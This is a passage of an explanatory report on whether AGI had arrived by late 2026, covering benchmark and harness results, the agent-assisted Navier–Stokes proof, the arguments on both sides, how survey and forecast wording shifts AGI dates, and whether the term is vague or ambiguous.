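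Astra's benchmark results are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on the second version of the OSWorld computer-use test. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark for AGI, so readers can pick scores to argue for or against calling Astra AGI.

Some figures in OpenAI's launch post also changed after publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of the post and found five altered numbers. Astra's stated hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

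### One model, two scores

The most quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The test's organisers ran it themselves, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores that Forrester repeated, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from how much of the model's reasoning is kept between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets Astra write notes and carry them forward, but discards the rest of its reasoning after each request. The other harness keeps that reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long.

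ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. With the harness that keeps Astra's earlier reasoning, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, even at the "none" setting. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore helped Astra much more than doing extra reasoning.

Before Astra came out, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, that the standard harness was holding back an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by discarding its reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument was reasonable. The standard harness is the fair choice for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal set-up. For a comparison with people, the 99.9% seems fairer, since the human players kept their memories between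 moves. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness too. That is a lot to ask, since most people would also do badly if they forgot their reasoning every few seconds.

ARC Prize tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. Forrester bases its verdict that Astra can build tools on these programs, but mentions them next to the 62.7% score, which came from different runs. The human players could not run code, so results from this harness aren't comparable with theirs.

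That human comparison is based on about 500 members of the public. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of moves among the people who finished it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if that paid for one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13.

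ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the fact.

ARC Prize had been more careful about treating success on the games as proof of AGI than about treating failure as proof of its absence. In April, when models were still failing the games, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, models had closed the gap with humans, and the dataset no longer supported that claim.

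Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, a version of Gemini 4 at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores appear to be each model's best with any harness, since the same page lists the original Astra release at 99.95%. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that the next version of the test will focus on invention.

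### A model, a team of agents or a whole company?

Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI published what looked like much stronger evidence. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that they can.

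An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, not Astra. OpenAI describes this model as "significantly more capable", and ran around 10,000 copies of it at once as agents for about 88 hours. Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it.

OpenAI's staff also helped by choosing the problems, giving different groups of agents different versions of the question, and moving agents to Navier–Stokes after other agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They used OpenAI's coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the rest.

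The AGI Society concludes that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Anyone who says that AGI has arrived could be talking about any of these:

| What is supposed to be AGI | Example | Strongest evidence by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a minimal harness | Astra with its own notes | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| A model with a good harness | Astra with its reasoning preserved | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
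| A team of agents, with people directing it | About 10,000 copies of OpenAI's internal model | The Navier–Stokes proof |
| A company's whole stock of systems | Everything OpenAI has, released or not | All of the above |

Nobody outside OpenAI could use the third or fourth model, so an employer who wants to know whether AGI can do the accounts should ignore them. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities has to consider them, because a model can do harm without being on sale.

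If we count all of a company's systems together, a large collection of narrow tools could qualify as AGI. The plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter has the same flaw. The second option is the most sensible default because it matches what customers get and still requires one system to do all the different tasks.

The team of agents should also be compared with a large group of people rather than with one mathematician working for a week. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents still did better than people by this fairer comparison, because a whole profession had tried for decades to find a proof without success. But this is only one task, and an extraordinary result in mathematics provides little evidence about whether the agents can arrange a meeting or calm an angry customer.

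### The case that it has

Several people had decided that AGI was here long before Astra. Agüera y Arcas, whose 2023 essay with Norvig put generality first, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that predicting the next word is an unusual narrow task because a model has to learn a great deal about the world to do it well, and can then respond to any request that someone can put into words. Some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess, but he thinks language and reasoning are not so cleanly separate in language models. This argument explains why the models are so broad, but it doesn't explain why breadth should be enough for AGI.

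The most careful case for "yes" appeared in the journal Nature in February 2026. Its authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
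2. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines in the same way.
4. By that standard, language models already do more than we require of a person.

Chen and colleagues also answer common objections. They argue that language models can be intelligent without setting their own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly but spoke only when asked would still be intelligent. Nor does a system have to be able to move, since the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesizer. Models need far more examples than children do, but in their view slow learning doesn't make the resulting skill any less real,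 just as a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year.

Chollet would reject that last example because he considers the faster learner the more intelligent of the two. More facts about language models would not settle this disagreement.

Philosophers who discussed the article on Daily Nous were mostly unconvinced. Tim Maudlin objected to the third step with an old thought experiment. A gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible message would behave perfectly in conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because if each word of a 30-word message had 1,000 plausible continuations, it would need $10^{90}$ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, since he only wants to show that something can give good answers without being intelligent. He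 is right about that, but his objection doesn't apply to definitions like that of Morris and colleagues, which consider only what a system can do.

Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by comparison with humans but call it a bias in favour of humans when critics ask for human abilities such as controlling a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because a person of very modest abilities has general intelligence, while many readers expect an AGI to be able to replace most office workers.

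The fourth step is probably the weakest, because an AI can do more than we ask of a person in an exam or a conversation without being able to do almost all the tasks that people can do. We credit strangers with general intelligence after a short chat because human abilities tend to occur together, which isn't true of AI abilities.

In his February post *AGI is Here*, Gordon Worley makes a smaller claim. He calls current systems "minimum viable AGI", meaning that it has become reasonable to consider them AGI, though not everyone will agree. He conceded to readers that he wasn't trying to argue rigorously about what counts as AGI. He was alarmed, and hoped that saying plainly that AGI had arrived would push people to act on the risks. Some readers replied that this would only make people anxious, or leave them underwhelmed when they tried the products.

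Forrester rates Astra "barely competent", the only one of these verdicts based on criteria published in advance. It credits Astra with building tools and, within a single session, teaching itself, but "the learning dies with the run". It rates collaboration the weakest of the three, since models can ask what a user wants but don't negotiate trade-offs or build up the shared background a colleague would have.

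### The case that it hasn't

Marcus has a concrete standard to offer in place of Huang's missing one. At the end of 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks, four for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people alive:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the characters' motives; do much the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
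| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. Each task has a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is fine. This is a sensible compromise between requiring one system to do every task and allowing a separate system for each.

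Only six of the tasks are at or below the level of an ordinary expert, so a system has to do at least two from the hardest group to reach eight. Hardly anyone could do that. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and this seems right. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would be evidence against it, so a system could fail the bet and still match ordinary adults at everything.

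*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing, when Astra came out, that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. That may partly reflect a lack of formal attempts. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that the last task is within reach, although the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is encouraging for the video game task, but ARC-AGI-3 uses simple grid games in which the player can think for as long as necessary between moves.

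Two of the people who made "AGI" a research field also say no. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things for him that he could do himself, though it does them faster. This is an odd reason to deny that a system is at human level, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would surely qualify. His better reason is that he finds Astra lacks a creative spark, which would be a real gap if other users find the same. The Navier–Stokes proof makes it harder to say that AI in general lacks creativity.

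Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the inefficiency of current systems. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This standard is stricter than human level because it requires a machine to beat people on both efficiency and ability. The evidence is mixed on a weaker standard that requires only equal efficiency. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

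Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right, but this counts against AGI only if the definition requires every human ability. Demis Hassabis sets such a standard. According to Bauschard, he wants the full range of human cognitive abilities at a reasonably consistent level, and suggests training a system on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it can come up with general relativity, though few eight-year-olds could do that either.

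The policy analyst Dean Ball thought that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR replied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it didn't, because it still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. She thought agents did worse than people on long, open-ended projects because they were poor at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that a better harness would not fix this.

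Cotra didn't find the debate over whether AGI has arrived very interesting, and suggested a different milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population". To reach it, AIs would have to be able to keep power stations running, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely if everyone on Earth died. She thought AIs would more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years, and expected many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd.

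### Facts and words

If both sides had a complete record of what a model can and can't do and still disagreed, their dispute would be about words. Agüera y Arcas, who cares about breadth, and Marcus, who cares about reliable, expert work, would probably still disagree. Ball and Cotra might not, because both were applying OpenAI's definition to the same model and would only have to agree on what "most" work means.

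The table applies the definitions to the strongest models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody has run the necessary tests for several definitions, so those verdicts are estimates.

| Definition or standard | Is it AGI? | Main reason | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, since 2023 | The models will attempt almost any task | Words: whether breadth is enough |
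| "Competent AGI" (Forrester) | Yes, barely | They build tools and learn within a session | Words: whether one domain under close supervision is general |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, according to them; doubtful if "almost all" is strict | Expert answers, but weaker open-ended work | Both |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | "Emerging", yes; "Competent", possibly | There is no agreed list of tasks | Both |
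| AGI score of 100% (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Very probably not | It requires full marks for long-term memory | Facts: nobody has published a score for these models |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Near-perfect scores, but only on closed games | Facts: how well they learn outside games |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | None met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's tests | Mostly facts, once someone specifies which work counts |
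| 15-minute AGI (Ngo) | Unknown | Nobody has compared them with experts across most fields | Facts |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not yet decided | The bet runs until the end of 2027 | Facts, with judges to settle them |
| Self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | No | People still run the mines, chip factories and power stations | Hardly anything today; the dispute is about when |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No answer | The formula has no threshold | Words: what score would count |

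## What does loose usage do to expectations?

The same model can be AGI by one definition and fall short by another, so a forecast of AGI depends on the forecaster's definition. In surveys of AI researchers, the wording of the question can move the forecast date by decades. There is much less evidence about customers, voters and officials, although people often assert that talk of AGI misleads them.

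### Every task or every occupation?

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of two questions about human-level AI (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question produced the often-quoted date of 2047, 69 years earlier than the date from the other.

One group of 1,714 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 estimated when it would be possible, for every occupation, to build machines that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

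Grace and colleagues then averaged the researchers' probabilities. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Even a small gap in this direction would be odd, because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job too, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gap is unlikely to come from the two groups having different views about AI. But the questions differed in more than one word. Before the occupation question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may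 also have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation", or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right, but they also found a gap of more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away.

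Forecasts also depend on the form in which people answer. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, while the other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. The 50% date for AI doing every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The effect can be much larger for very unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mentions a survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw some examples.

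Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six reported only the date for tasks, and none reported only the date for occupations. The sample is small, but it fits how often 2047 appears in the press.

Adamczewski prefers to combine the questions, since people will otherwise choose the date that suits them. Giving both equal weight and using medians instead of averages moves the 50% date to 2073. But if researchers understood the questions differently, a combined date answers neither. Adamczewski also recommends reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which is probably better because it shows the uncertainty.

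AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *FAQ* on methods, published in October 2025, said the results were "coming soon", but a review of AGI forecasts in early 2026 still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

A clearly worded forecast can still be wrong. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in less than three years.

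### Which AGI does the date refer to?

The forecasting website Metaculus has two popular questions about when the first "weakly general" and the first "general" AI system will be announced. The press often presents both as forecasts of AGI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the first question and November 8, 2030 for the second, each based on about 1,800 or 1,900 people.

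The weaker question requires a single system to pass several tests that a typical university-educated person would find easy. One is the kind of Turing test a chatbot must pass to win the Loebner Silver Prize, according to the copy of the criteria at Our World in Data (2023). The stricter question includes tests that only some people could pass, and it also requires robotic skills. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats one of those tests, a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which the judges try to expose the machine.

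The two forecasts have even moved in opposite directions. In October 2025, the median was October 2033 for the stricter question, which Barnett (2020) posted as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and August 15, 2027 for the weaker one. In about a year, the forecast for "general AI" moved three years closer, while the one for "weakly general AI" moved almost three weeks further away. A newspaper could have reported either change as the change in AGI forecasts.

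The weaker question may have stalled because of its unusual tests. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because the system must be unified and able to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s. A company has little reason to test its best model on this game, so the date may partly reflect when someone chooses to run the test.

Combining such forecasts can produce nonsense. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast for "general AI". Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, anyone who assumes "AGI" means the same thing in all three questions will conclude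 that superintelligence comes before general AI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a more careful definition. The institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The definition specifies the comparison group, the year and the price, which OpenAI's charter leaves open.

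The median expert's date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. The panel also forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. A footnote in the same post defines AGI as beating "the top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

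| Milestone | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI 2027" (State of AI Report, 2026) | Not specified | 2027 |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus, 2026) | One system passes several tests that most graduates would find easy | September 2027 |
| "General AI" (Metaculus, 2026) | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| "AGI" (expert panel, 2026) | Software beats 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at a limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
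| Every task (survey of AI researchers, 2023) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Every occupation (same survey) | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The first date in the table is the hardest to check. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, usually grades its own predictions strictly. It counted two of its ten predictions for the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A prediction with several conditions had to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so a year later Benaich will have to choose a definition after seeing the models.

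Survey answers about AGI are also hard to interpret when the question gives no date. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of surveyed AI researchers thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. The 51% could include both researchers who expect AGI in 2030 and researchers who expect it in 2300.

### How definitions get mixed

Researchers who avoid "AGI" often use "HLMI" (high-level or human-level machine intelligence) instead, but they don't agree on what that means either. AI Impacts defines it as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defined it as machines "collectively" beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as being better than humans at every cognitive task, and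 the median forecast there was 2030.

Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review from the think tank RAND, warns that much apparent disagreement comes from different definitions, but then makes this kind of mistake itself. In one passage, it compares the survey's date for automating all occupations, 2116, with a date of 2047 for machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by other researchers. The people who gave 2047 were asked about a much harder milestone, so a reader would wrongly conclude that they expected typical performance to take that long. The review also describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. RAND's researchers write that language models drafted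 most of the text and that they checked it themselves.

The review is still useful for explaining why pooled forecasts can mislead. Forecasting sites need questions they can settle, so they choose narrow tests, which AI tends to pass before it meets a broad definition. Adding these forecasts to a survey average makes the predicted date earlier. Forecasters also predict different stages. Computer scientists usually mean the first system with a given ability, perhaps inside a company, while economists mean visible effects on jobs and productivity. "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can therefore both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, for example, productivity gains took two to four decades to follow.

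RAND's researchers don't think that definitions explain all the disagreement, and the 2023 survey supports them. Adamczewski's tables show how people answered one question, asked in one format, about the chance that machines could do every task within 40 years. About one in seven said 10% or less, and about as many said 95% or more. Yet only 10% of the people AI Impacts asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

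Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. RAND's researchers found that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates, so the direction of the shift depends much less on wording than the dates do.

Definitions can also affect what people decide to do. The review mentions 2024 exercises in which participants acted out a government's response to AGI. Their policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. As the review describes them, the exercises didn't separate the effects of these two factors.

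### A disappointing launch as evidence

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, wrote on Twitter that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and distracting, and was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes this in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* and objects that Krishnan gave no reason except GPT-5.

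Zvi thought GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4, about as large as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, though he agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only a small improvement on the company's other recent models. The main difference was that OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but only one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users had already got used to most of the progress when GPT-5 came out. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles similarly called GPT-5 "basically in line with the projected trend".

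Another commentator, Prinz, blamed the name, which OpenAI gave to a cheap, fast model. The company could instead have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or waited four months and given the name to the model that had won gold at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. If Prinz is right, an official drew a conclusion about the future of AI partly from a company's choice of product name. OpenAI hadn't called GPT-5 AGI, and a Metaculus question on whether it would within 30 days resolved "no".

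One disappointing launch is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, and that a disappointing launch is twice as likely if AGI is more than five years away. After such a launch, the official should lower the estimate to about 18%. To justify lowering it to 1%, the launch would have to be about 42 times as likely if AGI is more than five years away. A company can easily overhype a model or name it badly whether or not AGI is near, so even a factor of two may be too high.

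The disagreement was partly about the word "imminent". Zvi thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it meant within several years, which is the period that matters for policy. Zvi wasn't predicting AGI by a particular date either, and would have been very surprised if Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by the end of 2026 had come true.

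One reader, Thane Ruthenis, agreed that progress was rapid but was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, because they lack the right kind of algorithm. Ruthenis still gave about a 20% chance to scenarios in which such models transform the world or wipe out humanity. An official who hears only that an expert doubts AGI is coming could wrongly conclude that the expert sees nothing to prepare for.

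By the autumn of 2026, the mood had reversed. The Washington trade press was running stories like *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. METR's time horizons had grown from about two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week. If "imminent" meant within several years, Krishnan's "proven wrong" was clearly premature. If it meant within a year, whether Krishnan was right depends on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and all the earlier disputes apply to that question.

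Some forecasters have avoided this problem by predicting something more specific. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world. In November, all of the forecasters expected this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

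They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. That is also a lot of weight to put on one estimate, especially since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But the estimate at least measures the speed of AI research, which is what their forecast is about, whereas the reception of GPT-5 mostly reflected disappointment.

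### What do the public and customers expect?

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. Respondents estimated when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for members of the public. The public also expected AI to have less impact on society by 2040. These results suggest that talk of AGI has not convinced the public that AI can do almost anything.

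This is weak evidence about how the word "AGI" affects expectations, because the software question described a task, not AGI. Someone can underestimate AI in general and still expect too much from a product called "AGI". The institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, so it doesn't show what the public thinks AGI is or whether they think it already exists.

A good poll would start by asking people to explain "AGI" in their own words, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. It would then ask half of them whether AGI exists, and the other half whether any AI can do most office jobs as well as an experienced employee. If the two halves answered very differently, the question about AGI would mostly measure what people associate with the word.

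The evidence on how marketing affects expectations is anecdotal so far. Andrew Ng's students who avoid certain subjects and the customers who complained about unreliable agents are examples of some people expecting too much, but the term "AGI" may not be the reason, since they also saw demonstrations, headlines and forecasts. None of the surveys described here tests whether changing only a product's name changes what people expect from it.

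A fairly inexpensive experiment could test how the label changes people's expectations. Researchers would show about 2,400 adults the same product page for the same agent, calling it an "AI agent", "15-minute AGI" or "AGI". Half of each group would also see the agent's success rate and the tasks it was tested on. Everyone would estimate the agent's chance of completing each of a dozen tasks, for which the researchers already know the true rates, and decide whether to let it send an important email without checking it first. If 50% of people trusted the agent with the email in one version and 60% did in another, an experiment with 400 people per version would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

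A week later, the researchers would ask everyone to describe the product to a friend in one sentence, to see how many still remember the "15-minute" part. If "15-minute AGI" raised expectations only among people who hadn't seen the success rate, companies could keep the label and publish the rate with it, but if people who had seen the rate still expected too much, the label itself would be the problem.

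## Should the term be kept, repaired or dropped?

Nobody has tested whether the label "AGI" by itself raises people's expectations, so the case against it depends mainly on arguments about what it means and how people use it. Critics variously call the term vague, ambiguous, incoherent, or coherent but harmful. People often fail to separate these criticisms, although they call for different remedies. A vague term may need a cut-off, while an ambiguous one needs speakers to say which meaning they intend. An incoherent term can't be repaired. If the term is harmful, a better definition might even increase the harm by making the term more respectable.

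### Vague or ambiguous?

A vague word has one meaning with borderline cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man has to lose before he is bald, but the word "bald" still works because there are plenty of clear cases. AGI is vague in the same way on any one definition. If AGI must match people at "most" cognitive tasks, a calculator clearly fails, a system that can do everything a capable adult can do clearly passes, and something in between is a borderline case. Anyone who needs a sharp line can draw one, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at 18.

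An ambiguous word, by contrast, has more than one meaning. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and specifying exactly where a riverbank ends doesn't settle which one a speaker means. One test for ambiguity is whether a person can both apply a word to something and deny that it applies, without contradiction, by switching meanings. "AGI" passes this test, because the strongest models of December 2026 are AGI if breadth is enough but not if AGI has to outperform people at most paid work. Moving a cut-off won't turn one of these standards into the other, because they measure different things.

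Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, imagines three people discussing AGI who think they mean the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means an AI that works exactly like a human brain and is conscious. The ambiguity also produces bad arguments. Someone could reason that AGI is here, that AGI can do most people's jobs, and that most jobs are therefore about to disappear. Each premise is true on some definition, but no single definition makes both true today.

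This is more a problem for particular claims than for the word itself. When Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived and gave no definition, nobody could show that he was wrong. Gary Marcus, whom Forrester quotes, called this "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The rest of a sentence usually shows which meaning of "bank" is intended, but it rarely does so for "AGI", so the speaker has to specify the meaning. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, points out that people now routinely say that AGI isn't a well-specified concept and then discuss AGI timelines anyway.

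Another way to remove the ambiguity is to declare most of the definitions wrong. One argument in the discussion of *AGI is Here* is that the term exists only as a contrast to narrow AI, so definitions that ignore this contrast are mistaken. The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) carries this argument further in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*. He reads "general" plainly and dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI found that GPT-3 could do many language tasks without specific training for them. He is sure that those researchers would have immediately called a 2026 model AGI if they had seen one.

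They may well have, and Sloan's reading fits the reason Goertzel and Legg chose the word. But it counts nearly every chatbot since 2020 as AGI, so the term could no longer distinguish GPT-3 from a model that writes most of a company's software. Most people also don't use the term this way, so this definition can't settle what they mean by it.

### Why the meanings came apart

The ambiguity used to matter less. Toner explains that if AI had improved evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But its abilities are very uneven, so it may meet some definitions long before others.

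Suppose only three abilities matter: answering expert questions, learning on the job and working with one's hands. If AI matched people at these in 2030, 2031 and 2032 respectively, then in 2030 it would meet a definition that requires only expert answers, in 2031 one that requires any two abilities, and in 2032 one that requires all three. Hardly anyone would care which definition a forecaster used. If the years were 2024, 2031 and 2050 instead, the choice of definition could change the forecast by up to 26 years.

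Uneven ability also explains why people don't "know it when they see it". In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the reaction to o3, released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that people were thinking of different kinds of work, since the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies so much from one field to another.

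Ethan Mollick called o3 a "jagged AGI". In November 2026, he used nearly the same phrase for Claude Fable 5.2, which he considers "almost" AGI by his limited definition. He says the newer model's weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. The two models differ greatly in ability, so "jagged AGI" indicates that a system's abilities are uneven but not how advanced they are.

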